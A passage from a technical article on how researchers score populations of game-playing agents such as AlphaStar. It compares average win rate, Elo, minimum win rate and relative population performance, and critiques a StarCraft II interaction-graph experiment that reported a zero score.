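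The theorem covers only deterministic strategies, which always do the same thing in the same situation. AlphaStar's agents choose some of their moves at random, and random choices would garble a long code. If each signal had a 1% chance of going wrong, a message of 1,000 signals would arrive intact about once in 23,000 games. Players could repeat each signal to correct the errors, but that would leave room for fewer messages.

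The same reviewer nevertheless thought the theorem had a useful lesson for people who train agents. An agent that trains against one deterministic opponent learns only about the situations that opponent leads it into. Another opponent can lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it may play terribly even if it uses no code and was not designed to lose. To rule this out by practising against old opponents, the agent might need to remember exponentially many of them.

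## How is a population scored against a test set of opponents?

Researchers have every member of the population play every opponent in the test set, record the win rates in a matrix and reduce the matrix to a single number. That number is usually an Elo rating, the average win rate, the minimum win rate or relative population performance (RPP). These measure different things, so a population can score well on one and badly on another.

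All of these scores also depend on who is in the test set. A player who always chooses rock wins two-thirds of games against two scissors players and one paper player, but only a third against two paper players and one scissors player. If the set has no scissors player, rock looks like a worse version of paper, even though only rock beats scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) warned in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly observed.

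### The worst result over all opponents

A score that took every possible opponent into account would not depend on anyone's choice of test set. Garnelo and colleagues define an agent's performance in this way, as its worst result:

f(v) = the minimum of φ(v, w) over all opponents w

Here φ(v, w) is agent *v*'s expected result against opponent *w*. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock gets the lowest possible score, and mixing all three moves equally gets the highest, which is that of an even match.

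Researchers can't list every possible opponent in StarCraft II, so they take the minimum score over a test set. Leaving opponents out can only raise the minimum, so the result is either correct or too high. Researchers can therefore use a finite test set to find a weakness in an agent, but not to prove that it has none.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured how much a fixed set of opponents can understate a program's weakness. They used 43 programs, most of them entries to competitions in the early 2000s, that try to predict each other over 1,000 consecutive throws. For each program, they found the member of the set that beat it by the most, then trained eight learning agents against the same program and took the best result. On average, the most successful opponent in the set won by 316 points per 1,000 throws,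 and the best trained agent won by 420. Testing against the fixed set therefore revealed about three-quarters of the weakness that training revealed, and the trained agents may have missed some of it as well.

The main alternative to a fixed test set is to train a new opponent against each agent. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) did this for programs that play Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The opponent trained against the paper's own program won 8.41% of games, while the one trained against a standard self-play program won 25.53%, which suggests that the paper's program is harder to exploit. However, an agent also looks hard to exploit if its opponent's training goes badly. In StarCraft II, this method would also require a long training run for every agent scored.

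A population can also mix its members. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed population effectivity, which is the score of the population's best mixture when each mixture is judged against its worst opponent. This is the ideal measure for a whole population, and it also ranges over all possible opponents.

### Average win rate and Elo

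Let W(a, b) be the probability that agent *a* beats test opponent *b*, and let the test set have *n* opponents. The agent's average win rate is

(1/n) × the sum of W(a, b) over all test opponents b

A population's score is the average win rate of its best single agent against the test opponents. This score rewards beating many opponents and weights them all equally. Suppose agent X wins 90% of its games against each of nine opponents and none against the tenth, while agent Y wins 60% against all ten. X scores 81% and Y only 60%, even though anyone who knows about the tenth opponent can beat X every time by choosing it.

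An Elo rating has the same limitation. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for agents that learn StarCraft II only from recorded human games, fixes the test opponents' ratings in advance, then fits the new agent's rating so that the Elo model predicts the agent's results as closely as possible. In the standard version of this fit, the best rating is the one at which the total predicted wins equal the total actual wins. Because the opponents' ratings are fixed, Elo therefore ranks agents in the same order as average win rate.

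Elo changes the spacing between agents' scores. Against opponents of equal strength, going from a 98% to a 99% win rate adds about as many points as going from 50% to 67%, because each step roughly doubles the odds of winning. This helps separate very strong agents, but an agent that wins every game has no finite rating, and Mathieu and colleagues note that researchers would then have to add stronger opponents.

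### Minimum win rate

The minimum win rate is the agent's result against its worst test opponent:

the minimum of W(a, b) over all test opponents b

This score is high only if a population has no bad matchup, so X scores 0 and Y scores 60%. Vinyals and colleagues used a variant to check whether AlphaStar's agents forgot how to beat earlier versions of themselves. But the score doesn't measure how heavily a player beats weak opponents. In Lanctot and colleagues' study of repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws at random is almost impossible to exploit but gains nothing on average, whereas the best program won by an average of 288 points per 1,000 throws and was nearly as hard to exploit. They argue for reporting both average winnings and exploitability.

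Mathieu and colleagues call their worst-case score "robustness" and compute it against six reference agents and the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. Their formula is one minus the minimum win rate, which would give the best agents the lowest scores. But the published results fit the minimum win rate itself, since the final version of AlphaStar has a robustness of 100%.

These results also show that agents can rank differently against a single opponent than against the whole set. Against the built-in opponent alone, an agent called Offline Actor-Critic won 98% of its games and one that plans ahead by search won 95%. Over the whole set, the search agent scored higher on both robustness (50% vs. 43%) and Elo (1,578 vs. 1,548).

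An agent can still have high robustness despite a bad matchup, because each win rate is averaged over the nine combinations of races the two sides can play. An agent that lost every game as Zerg against Protoss and won all its others would have a robustness of 89%.

### Relative population performance

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced RPP because scores for individual agents say little in a cyclic game. They treat the choice of agents as a game between two populations. Each side picks a mixture of its own members, and the score is the expected result when both mixtures form a Nash equilibrium:

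RPP = the sum of p_i × q_j × W(a_i, b_j) over all pairs of agents

Here p_i is the probability of picking agent a_i from the population, and q_j is the probability of picking opponent b_j from the test set. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, RPP equals the highest win rate that the population can guarantee against every test opponent by mixing its members. It is population effectivity with a test set in place of all possible opponents.

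Balduzzi and colleagues proved several useful properties:

- If a game has more than one equilibrium, they all give the same RPP.
- If agents can be ranked from worst to best, RPP just compares the best agent on each side.
- Adding an agent to a population never lowers its RPP, since the mixture can leave that agent out. For the same reason, adding an opponent to the test set never raises it.

RPP does little to measure how well a population punishes mistakes. For example, two populations might each contain a rock, a paper and a scissors agent, but agents in the first win almost every game they should win, while those in the second win only slightly more than half. The two populations would come out even against each other, but the first would do much better against an opponent who always chose rock.

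Garnelo and colleagues point out that average win rate is a special case of RPP in which the test population has only one member, a player who picks uniformly at random from the test set. RPP against the full test set lets the other side pick whatever hurts the population most, instead of drawing an opponent at random.

### Zero can mean an even match or certain defeat

As with tables of results, papers report RPP on different scales:

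| Scale | Certain defeat | Even match | Certain win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Win probability minus one half | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Payoff (win 1, loss −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-odds | −∞ | 0 | ∞ |

The meaning of a zero score varies between papers. Balduzzi and colleagues subtract one half from the win probability or convert it to log-odds, so an even match scores zero and swapping the players only changes the sign. Li and colleagues also put an even match at zero, and they read a positive RPP as a sign that their population had improved. Vinyals and colleagues use win probabilities, so zero is the worst possible score. Garnelo and colleagues use both conventions. Their general definition puts an even match at zero, but their StarCraft II results are win probabilities, so the RPP of zero they report there means certain defeat.

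A population's score against itself shows whether a paper uses win probabilities, because that score is 0.5 for win probabilities and 0 for the other scales. The first three scales differ only by stretching and shifting the numbers, so the equilibrium mixtures stay the same and one can convert the final score directly. For example, an RPP of 0.25 in win probability becomes 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5 as a payoff. Log-odds stretch the scale much more near its ends, which can change the equilibrium mixtures, so the final score alone is not enough to convert to or from log-odds.

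### An example with four specialists

Suppose a population has four specialists, and each always beats a different quarter of the test set and loses to the rest:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Ben** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Cem** | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Dee** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each specialist has an average win rate of 25%, so that is the population's figure. Each has a minimum win rate of 0.

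If each specialist plays a quarter of the population's games, the population wins 25% of them against any opponent, because each opponent loses to only one specialist. The population cannot guarantee more than this, because when its opponents are one from each quarter of the test set, played equally often, every specialist wins exactly 25%. The RPP is therefore 25%, or −0.5 as a payoff.

The score is low because a specialist has to be chosen before the opponent is known. If the choice came afterwards, the population would win every game, since it has an answer to every opponent. Covering all the strategies is therefore not enough to make the four specialists a strong population. A single agent that recognised its opponent during the game and switched plans could do much better.

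The average and RPP agree here because the quarters are equally large. They separate when the test set changes. Suppose each quarter has one opponent, and someone adds more:

| Test set | Best average win rate | RPP |
|---|---|---|
| One opponent from each quarter | 25% | 25% |
| The same, plus nine copies of the opponent Ann beats | 77% | 25% |
| One from each quarter, plus one that beats all four specialists | 20% | 0% |

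The copies add no new strategy, so RPP stays the same, but they triple the best average because Ann now beats ten of the 13 opponents. Adding the opponent that beats everyone lowers the average by only five points but reduces RPP to zero, because no mixture of the four can beat that opponent.

The average is the better score when opponents are expected to appear in roughly the same proportions as in the test set, and RPP is better when an opponent will look for a weakness. Averages are risky when the right proportions are unknown, as they usually are for a hand-made test set. Elo has the same problem, and *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists vulnerability to redundant data as a drawback of Elo ratings.

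*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) offered a compromise called Nash averaging. It finds the equilibrium of the game between the agents and uses the equilibrium probabilities as weights for an average. If several equilibria exist, it takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Copies of an opponent then share the weight that a single copy would have had. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that evaluators can therefore include all their data without first removing duplicates.

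Nash averaging can also select a test set. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated football, applied it to ten trained teams and kept the three that received any weight. These three had different styles, and their results against each other were non-transitive. The method keeps a test set small and varied, but it discards teams for being weak against the other candidates. A discarded team might still have exposed a weakness in some later agent.

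### How researchers make StarCraft II test sets

A varied test set takes a lot of resources to build in StarCraft II because someone has to train or program every opponent. Vinyals and colleagues made three sets of opponents for AlphaStar.

One test set consists of 17 "validation agents", each of which plays a strategy that the researchers picked by hand, such as early flying units or a rush with Photon Cannons. AlphaStar's network can take a description of a strategy as an extra input, made up of a build order and a list of the units, buildings and upgrades that appear during the game. The main agents' descriptions came from randomly chosen human games. The researchers gave each validation agent a fixed description and trained it without exploiters.

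The league did not train against these 17 validation agents, so they test how its agents cope with unfamiliar opponents. The researchers ran 160 games against each one and counted how many of the 17 won more than 80. This count is rather coarse, because a main agent that loses 79 games to 81 gets the same score as one that loses all 160.

The researchers used a larger set of 57 agents for ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The set combines the 17 validation agents with 40 early Protoss agents from the full league, half of them league exploiters. The exploiters add strategies that nobody had to devise in advance. But the researchers chose early agents because they were weaker, so the set is better at separating mid-strength agents than at finding flaws in strong ones.

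The third set, the "fixed opponents", is an equal mixture of the first ten Protoss league exploiters. Agents trained against the same ten opponents they were later scored against, so it is not strictly a test set. It was meant to compare how well different learning methods found a best response to a known mixture, and it was used to compare training with and without the opponent's observations.

All of these opponents began by imitating human games, and people chose the validation agents' strategies, so the opponents probably cover familiar human strategies well and unusual ones poorly. The seven opponents in *AlphaStar Unplugged* are likely to be even less varied, since the six reference agents share a network design and learned from the same recordings.

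### Does a more varied test set give better scores?

Garnelo and colleagues tested this in simpler games. They trained 15 populations of four agents with each of nine methods and kept the ten most diverse populations from each method, 90 in total. They computed the RPP of these populations against different groups of opponents, which they call evaluators, and compared the results.

The diversity measure is a formula from Balduzzi and colleagues. It takes a population's payoffs against itself, replaces every loss with zero and averages the results, weighting each agent by its equilibrium probability. A population of one rock, one paper and one scissors agent scores 1/3, because three of the nine possible pairings are wins. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only that agent and the score is zero, however varied the losing agents are.

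The main test was a modified rock-paper-scissors in which each strategy is a point on a plane. The plane has three hills, one for each throw, and the higher a strategy is on the rock hill, the more rock it contains. A stronger rock strategy also beats a weaker one, so the game involves some skill as well as the usual rock-paper-scissors cycle. The game is simple enough that the researchers knew every strategy in its equilibrium and could use those strategies as a "ground truth" evaluator.

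Scores from a diverse evaluator matched the ground truth better than scores from one with low diversity. The difference was larger in a version with seven hills. The researchers showed the match in plots but did not quantify it.

The result is believable, but it is easy to get in such a small game. An evaluator with one agent near the top of each hill contains almost every strategy that matters. Garnelo and colleagues also used more and less diverse evaluators in Colonel Blotto. Both Blotto and StarCraft II have too many strategies to list, so neither has a ground truth for judging which evaluator is more accurate.

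The case for a varied test set is stronger when the score is a worst case. Adding an opponent can lower a minimum win rate or an RPP but never raise it, and the test-set figure is never below the true one. Each addition therefore either leaves the score unchanged or brings it closer to the true value. Adding opponents can move an average further from its true value, as in the example with nine copies of Ann's opponent. This argument assumes exact win rates, but in practice researchers have to estimate them.

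### How many games are enough?

If an agent's true win rate against some opponent is *w*, the chance that it loses all of *N* games is

(1 − w)^N

Vinyals and colleagues played 160 games against each validation agent. If the agent being tested lost all 160, its true win rate could still be above zero. An agent with a 1% win rate would lose every game about one time in five. At a win rate of about 1.9%, the chance falls to 5%, which makes 1.9% the upper limit at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit for an agent with no wins is 3 divided by the number of games, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 games without a win.

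A win rate of 1.9% can be much better for learning than a win rate of 0, because even three wins in 160 games give an agent something to reinforce. For most other purposes, the two results are equally bad.

Noise also makes worst-case scores too low. If an agent were exactly even with all 17 validation agents and played 160 games against each, its measured win rates would scatter around 50%, typically by about four percentage points, and the lowest would be around 43% on average. The average over all 2,720 games would almost always be within two points of 50%. Lanctot and colleagues saw this effect with their random player, which should break even against everyone. Its worst measured result was a loss of about nine points per 1,000 throws, which they attributed partly to taking the maximum of many noisy estimates.

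A worst-case score looks too good if the test set has few opponents and too bad if each pair plays few games. Fixing both problems requires many games. Playing four agents against the 57 opponents in AlphaStar's ablation set, with 160 games per pair, takes 36,480 games, or about 250 days of play at ten minutes each, although computers can run many games in parallel.

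## What did the interaction-graph experiment find, and what does its zero mean?

Garnelo and colleagues trained five small populations of StarCraft II agents that differed in who practised against whom. In four of them, the best agent won between 43% and 47% of its games against a set of test opponents, and in the fifth it won 30%. Yet all five populations had an RPP of zero. Probably each population faced at least one test opponent that beat all its members every time. One such opponent is enough to make the RPP zero, however well the population does against the others.

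### Five ways to match four agents

An interaction graph shows which members of a population each agent trains against, and how often. Its arrows need not run both ways, so agent 1 may learn from its games against agent 2 while agent 2 learns nothing from them. In the study's simpler games, the training program repeatedly picked a learner at random, picked an opponent according to the weights on the arrows, and updated only the learner from their game.

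The idea is to let agents specialise. If they all train against everyone, they share one objective, so there is little pressure on them to become different. In a non-transitive game, what an agent learns from one opponent can also conflict with what it learns from another, so training against a mixture may not improve it in any clear direction.

Garnelo and colleagues compared nine graphs in Colonel Blotto and their variants of rock-paper-scissors, then tried five of them in StarCraft II with four agents each:

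| Graph | Training opponents |
|---|---|
| **All-to-all** | Every agent trains against all four members, including itself |
| **Hierarchical cycle** | Agent 1 trains against 2, 2 against 3, and 3 against 1; agent 4 trains against the other three |
| **Cycle** | Agent 1 trains against 2, 2 against 3, 3 against 4, and 4 against 1 |
| **Rectified Nash** | Agents in the population's equilibrium mixture train against members they already beat; the rest train against themselves |
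| **Self-play** | Each agent trains only against a past version of itself |

The hierarchical cycle suits rock-paper-scissors particularly well. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained four strategies in this arrangement, and the three in the cycle became rock, paper and scissors. The fourth was arbitrary, because every strategy breaks even on average against those three.

Rectified Nash is the only one of the five graphs that changes during training. Balduzzi and colleagues designed it to make agents build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses. Under the opposite rule, an agent trains only against members of the population that beat it. Garnelo and colleagues concluded from the simpler games that this rule makes agents less exploitable, but they did not try it in StarCraft II.

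For StarCraft II, they used AlphaStar's network design, its observations and actions, and its initial training on human games. To limit the game's complexity, the agents played only Protoss, on a single map called Kairos Junction. There were no exploiters and no saved checkpoints, so agents could not practise against a store of old opponents as AlphaStar's did. (This makes the "past version" in self-play a little puzzling. It was presumably a very recent copy.)

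Each training run lasted 3 billion learner steps. If Vinyals and colleagues counted steps the same way, a run would take about 17 hours at AlphaStar's speed of 50,000 steps a second, whereas AlphaStar's agents trained for 44 days. Even the AlphaStar team's smaller experiments on the same map lasted up to 10 billion steps.

The test opponents were simple pre-trained agents that each followed a set strategy, modelled on those in the AlphaStar paper.

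### What the five populations did

| Graph | Performance | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All-to-all** | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| **Hierarchical cycle** | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| **Cycle** | 30% | 74% | 12% |
| **Rectified Nash** | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| **Self-play** | 44% | 53% | 0% |

Performance is the average win rate of the population's best agent against the test opponents. The other two columns describe which units the agents built during the last 700 million steps of training. The paper lists 19 Protoss units. φ_a(u) is the share of games in which agent *a* built unit *u*.

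Coverage is the share of the 19 units that the population built reasonably often:

coverage = (number of units whose φ, averaged over the four agents, is at least 5%) / 19

The five scores correspond to 17, 14, 14, 12 and 10 units. A unit that only one of the four agents builds makes the list if that agent builds it in at least 20% of its games, since 20% divided by four is 5%.

Diversity compares the agents in pairs:

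diversity = the minimum over pairs *a*, *b* of the maximum over units *u* of (φ_a(u) − φ_b(u))²

For each pair of agents, the measure takes the unit on which they differ most and squares the difference. If one agent builds Void Rays in 80% of its games and another in 20%, the difference is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. The population's score is the lowest score among its pairs. All-to-all's 39% therefore means that any two of its agents differed by at least about 62 percentage points on some unit. In the cycle, the most similar pair differed by at most about 35 points on any unit.

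The score counts only the most similar pair, so two nearly identical agents bring it to zero even if the other two are very different. Self-play's 0% therefore shows only that at least two of its agents built every unit at nearly the same rate. These agents never played each other in training, so they developed the same habits independently, perhaps because they started from the same model trained to imitate human games.

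Both measures are crude. An agent that attacks with Zealots in the third minute may get the same score for that unit as one that adds them to a large army in the twelfth. The data also come from training games, so they partly reflect the opponents. An agent that adapts its army will build a wider range of units if it plays several kinds of opponent, as it does under all-to-all, than if it plays only itself.

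High coverage doesn't necessarily mean that agents discovered new units, either. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's agents could build every unit in the game after imitating humans, before any reinforcement learning. Agents in the all-to-all graph may have forgotten fewer of these units. Garnelo and colleagues call the all-to-all graph's ability to explore the strategy space an unforeseen success, but their measure does not distinguish units discovered during reinforcement learning from units retained from imitation.

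The all-to-all result is still surprising. In the simpler games, populations whose agents all had the same objective tended to converge on one strategy, while graphs with one-way cycles kept the agents' strategies different. In StarCraft II, all-to-all had the most diverse population, and the plain cycle's best agent was much weaker than the best agent from any other graph. An agent in a cycle has only one opponent and may learn to beat it at the expense of playing well against others. That can't be the whole explanation, because a self-play agent also has only one opponent, and the best self-play agent won 44%.

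Rectified Nash failed for a clearer reason. According to Garnelo and colleagues, its equilibrium collapsed onto a single agent and the population could not recover. Once one agent beats all the others, it is the only one in the equilibrium mixture. The others then train against themselves and not against the agent they most need to beat. From then on the graph works much like self-play, and its scores are close to self-play's in all three columns.

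This result also fits poorly with one of the study's conclusions. In both the full paper and a shorter version, Garnelo and colleagues say the StarCraft II results seem to agree with the idea that an agent can specialise by focusing on opponents it already beats. Rectified Nash was the only graph in the experiment that used this rule, and its diversity was 3%.

### Why the RPP was zero

Garnelo and colleagues explain that each of their populations had an RPP of 0 because none was "able to get non-zero win rate against entire test set".

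The zero cannot mean that the agents won no games, because the best ones won 30% to 47%. It also cannot mean an even match, because these scores are win probabilities and an even match would be 50%.

Even if each agent had some opponent it never beat, that alone would not make the RPP zero, because another member of the population might beat that opponent. Each of the four specialists in the previous section never beats three-quarters of its opponents, but their population still has an RPP of 25%.

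The sentence makes sense if, for each population, at least one test opponent beat all four members. RPP is the highest win rate that a population can guarantee by mixing its members. When the table contains win probabilities, this is zero exactly when some test opponent beats every member every time. The proof has two halves:

- **If there is such an opponent, the RPP is zero.** Every member has a win rate of 0 against it. A mixture's win rate is a weighted average of its members' win rates, and any weighted average of zeros is zero.
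- **If there is no such opponent, the RPP is above zero.** Each test opponent then loses at least occasionally to some member. Suppose the population plays its four members equally often. Against any opponent, it wins at least a quarter as often as the member that does best against that opponent, which is more than zero. The test set is finite, so the lowest of these win rates is also more than zero.

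The paper's formula counts only wins, so an opponent that drew some games and won the rest would also produce a zero.

All this assumes that the researchers calculated the RPP correctly. If they saw that every agent had a win rate of zero against some opponent and concluded that the RPP must be zero, they may have been wrong. Their sentence does not rule out this mistake; only the win rates against each opponent could. But several of them had helped to introduce RPP in 2019, which makes the mistake less likely.

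### How much one opponent can change

The same argument gives limits on the RPP when it is not zero. For each test opponent, find the best win rate that any member achieves against it. Let *m* be the smallest of these numbers, so *m* measures how well the population's best answer works against its most difficult opponent. If the population has *k* members, then

m / k ≤ RPP ≤ m

Playing all the members equally often wins at least *m*/*k* against every opponent, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit is *m* because there is an opponent against which even the best member wins only *m*, and no mixture can do better against that opponent than the best member does.

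With four agents, the RPP is therefore between a quarter of *m* and *m*. The four specialists are at the lower limit, with an *m* of 100% and an RPP of 25%.

An invented population shows how a zero RPP can go with a respectable average:

| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Opponent 4 | Opponent 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 46% |
| **B** | 60% | 80% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 42% |
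| **C** | 30% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 0% | 42% |
| **D** | 50% | 40% | 30% | 80% | 0% | 40% |

A has the best average, 46%, which is about the same as the hierarchical cycle's score. The RPP is 0 because no agent ever beats opponent 5.

Now suppose D learns to beat opponent 5 in 10% of games and nothing else changes. D's average rises to 42%, so A is still the best single agent and the population's average win rate stays at 46%. The RPP, however, rises from 0 to 10%. Guaranteeing that 10% requires choosing D for every game, because A, B and C always lose to opponent 5. D wins at least 30% of games against each of the other four opponents, so its lowest win rate is the 10% against opponent 5.

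Removing opponent 5 from the original table has a much larger effect, raising the RPP from the lowest possible score to 53%. The population can then play A in 9 of every 30 games, C in 13 and D in 8, which wins 53% of games against each of the four remaining opponents. No other mixture guarantees more.

RPP is limited as a way to compare weak populations because it gives a population with one hopeless matchup the same zero as one that never wins a game. Because all five of their populations scored zero, Garnelo and colleagues needed another score to tell them apart.

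### A score for the best agent only

The chosen measure is the average win rate of the best single agent. It separates the populations, but it does not serve the main purpose of scoring a population.

Mixing agents cannot improve this score, because a mixture's average win rate is a weighted average of its members' average win rates and so cannot exceed the highest of them. The score would be the same whether the other three agents were copies of the best one or lost every game they played.

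Among the first four opponents in the invented table, no single agent wins more than 30% against its worst opponent, but A, C and D together can guarantee 53%. The substitute score does not reflect this advantage.

This matters for the study's best-known StarCraft II finding, that more diverse populations did not necessarily perform better. Garnelo and colleagues give two quite different reasons for wanting diversity in the agents they train:

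- A diverse population can cover more strategies, so some member has an answer to each opponent.
- Agents that practise against diverse partners may become stronger individually.

Because the members of most of these populations trained against one another, the substitute score can detect the second benefit, but it cannot detect the first. In effect, the experiment tested whether a varied group of training partners produces one good agent.

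In the simpler games, where diversity went with better performance, the researchers scored whole populations by RPP and measured diversity by the agents' results against each other, instead of by the units they built. Moving to StarCraft II therefore changed the game and both measures at once. The link between diversity and performance may have weakened because StarCraft II is more complex, as the paper suggests, but the change in either measure could also be responsible.

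Even the published scores don't clearly show that the link is weak. Across the five populations, performance has a correlation of 0.37 with diversity and 0.06 with coverage, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Without the plain cycle, a fairly varied population that played badly, the correlations rise to 0.96 and 0.86, so the low figures are due almost entirely to that one population. Five points are too few to establish a relationship or to rule one out, and the other four populations differ by only four percentage points in performance.

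There are still good reasons to doubt that diversity automatically helps. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied diversity measures that compare agents by their results against a given set of opponents. They measured a population's strength by how well its best mixture of agents does against the opponent hardest for that mixture, and proved that either diversity or strength can increase without the other. Rewarding unusual results can even encourage an agent to lose on purpose. The proof does not cover unit counts, but these are even less closely related to strength, since two agents with completely different armies can lose to the same early attack.

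Yao and colleagues proposed rewarding a new agent for playing differently from every mixture of the existing ones. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others, again scoring the whole population by its best mixture. One of their games was 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. They trained populations in four standard ways, each with and without the diversity reward.

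With little training, the reward made all four kinds of population easier to exploit. With eight times as much training, it made three of them harder to exploit and the fourth slightly easier. In the best case, estimated exploitability fell from 0.23 to 0.15. A new method that chose agents by how much they improved the whole population reached 0.05. Zhang and colleagues conclude that favouring diverse agents does not reliably help on its own.

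Goofspiel is far simpler than StarCraft II, but the Goofspiel experiment is a fairer test of diversity because complementary agents can raise the score. The mixed result suggests that Garnelo and colleagues might not have found a simple relationship in StarCraft II even with a better score, though their experiment can't confirm this.

### Results the paper does not give

The most important omission is the table of win rates against each test opponent. Without it, readers cannot tell which opponents were unbeaten or whether the same one defeated all five populations.

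The average win rates limit how many opponents could have been unbeatable. An agent that wins 47% of its games overall must sometimes beat at least 47% of its opponents, because it cannot win more than 100% of its games against any of them. At most 53% of the test set can therefore have been unbeatable for the best all-to-all agent, and so for its population. For the cycle, the limit is 70%. The all-to-all population's zero could come from a single opponent or from half the test set.

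Garnelo and colleagues do not say how many test opponents they used. If they used 17, the number of validation agents for AlphaStar, the all-to-all population failed to beat between one and nine of them.

They also leave out the number of games per pair, which affects how far the true value could be from zero. At 95% confidence, an agent that never won could still have a true win rate of almost 2% over AlphaStar's 160 games per validation agent, or as high as 14% over 20 games per pair. A population containing an agent with that 14% win rate might have a true RPP of 14%, provided the agent did at least as well against everyone else.

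The paper also doesn't report how many times it repeated the StarCraft II runs, although it reports 15 populations per graph for the simpler games. Each of the five coverage scores matches a whole number of units out of 19, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Averages over several populations would usually include fractions, such as 13.5 units, so the table probably describes one population per graph.

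If so, the order of the top four graphs means little. Even with 17 opponents and 160 games against each, chance in the test games alone could reverse a gap of one point, and a second training run might change the scores by much more. The cycle's 30% is far enough below the rest to suggest a real weakness, though it too may be the result of one unlucky run.

The zero is better supported than the ranking because it appeared in all five populations despite their different training partners. But the five results are not independent, because all 20 agents had the same network design and the same kind of initial training, and they faced the same test opponents.

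## Why can a trained population never beat some opponent?

A trained population most likely never beats some opponent because it never met a similar one in training. Garnelo and colleagues trained each StarCraft II agent only against members of its own population of four, so it may never have faced the strategy that later beat it. Training itself can also fail in five ways. An agent may get no useful signal from games it always loses, or what it learns from one opponent may undo what it learned from another. The whole population may settle on one style, forget how to beat opponents it no longer meets, or have too few members to cover the styles that matter. Researchers have seen some of these failures in StarCraft II and others only in simpler games, and nobody has shown which of them produced the RPP of zero.

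### An agent that always loses learns nothing from the result

Actor-critic learning adjusts each action in proportion to G − V(s), the result minus the predicted result. Against an opponent that wins every game, G is always −1. The network learns to predict this, so V(s) also settles at −1. The difference is then −1 − (−1) = 0, so neither the agent's good actions nor its bad ones get any adjustment.

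A worse prediction would not help. If V stayed at 0, every action would get an adjustment of −1, but an agent cannot make all its actions less likely because their probabilities have to add up to 1. The adjustments would cancel out over many games.

The same cancelling shows what happens when wins are rare. Suppose the agent wins a share *p* of its games and loses the rest. Let D_win be the average change to the network that makes its won games more likely, and D_loss the same for its lost games. These changes cancel over all games, so

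p × D_win + (1 − p) × D_loss = 0

Wins count as +1 and losses as −1, so the average adjustment is

p × D_win − (1 − p) × D_loss = 2p × D_win

The agent moves towards whatever won, but the factor *p* makes the movement tiny when wins are rare and stops it at *p* = 0. Subtracting V does not change the average movement. *Zero Collapse* (2026), a study of learning where rewards drop off suddenly, found that subtracting a prediction steadies learning while some attempts still succeed, but gives no systematic direction for recovery once they effectively stop succeeding.

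If an agent has one chance in 10,000 of winning, the probability that it loses all of its first *N* games is 0.9999^N. The same formula appears in *I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, for the chance that every attempt at a problem fails and the attempts give no basis for comparison. For the StarCraft II agent,

- a first win becomes more likely than not after 6,932 games,
- after 10,000 games there is still a 37% chance that it has not won,
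- it takes about 30,000 games to bring that chance down to 5%.

An agent that wins one game in 10,000 against some opponent would need an average of 69 days to win once, at ten minutes a game. Large laboratories can shorten the wait by playing games in parallel. Vinyals and colleagues ran 16,000 at a time for each learning agent, and the first batch would include at least one win four times out of five. Learning from the win is the bigger problem, because one win is little evidence of which of the game's roughly 1,600 decisions mattered, and the next may be 10,000 games away and won in a different way. If a learner step is one decision, the 3 billion steps in a run by Garnelo and colleagues amount to about 1.9 million games. Even if an agent had played all of them against this one opponent, it would have won only about 190.

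AlphaStar's agents also got a reward for following human build orders and a penalty for straying from human play. These signals keep changing an agent's behavior while it loses, whether or not the changes help it win.

One learner can beat an opponent that another cannot. In *NeuPL*, Liu and colleagues tested this in running-with-scissors, a game in which two players move around collecting rock, paper and scissors items and then compare what they hold. Each player sees only a small area, so it must infer what the other is collecting. They trained new agents against fixed mixtures of earlier ones. Agents that started from scratch slowly learned to beat a mixture of two simple opponents, but despite prolonged training they failed against mixtures of four or seven, which included more sophisticated players. Agents that started with parts of an already trained network succeeded. Rewards in this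 game depend on what the players have collected, so the failures may be due as much to missing skills as to getting the same result every game.

In StarCraft II, the clearest case of a missing learning signal is the 2017 experiment in which no agent won a game against the easiest built-in opponent. The AlphaStar team also gave exploiters easier opponents when their chance of winning fell below 20%. A missing signal could explain the zero in the 2021 study too, but this is only an inference and doesn't fit very well, because the populations did not train against the test opponents. Their members all started from the same kind of imitation, so they probably won a fair share of games against one another. The signal could still have faded if one member became much stronger than an agent training against it.

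### What an agent learns from one opponent can undo what it learned from another

When an agent trains against several opponents, each pushes its network in some direction. Garnelo and colleagues proved that these directions never conflict in a game where ratings determine the results. Let φ(v, w) be agent *v*'s expected result against opponent *w*, and suppose that

φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w))

where *f* gives each agent a single rating and σ is an increasing function, such as the curve in the Elo model. Training changes *v* and leaves *w* fixed. By the chain rule, the direction that improves *v*'s result fastest is

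∇φ(v, w) = σ′(f(v) − f(w)) × ∇f(v)

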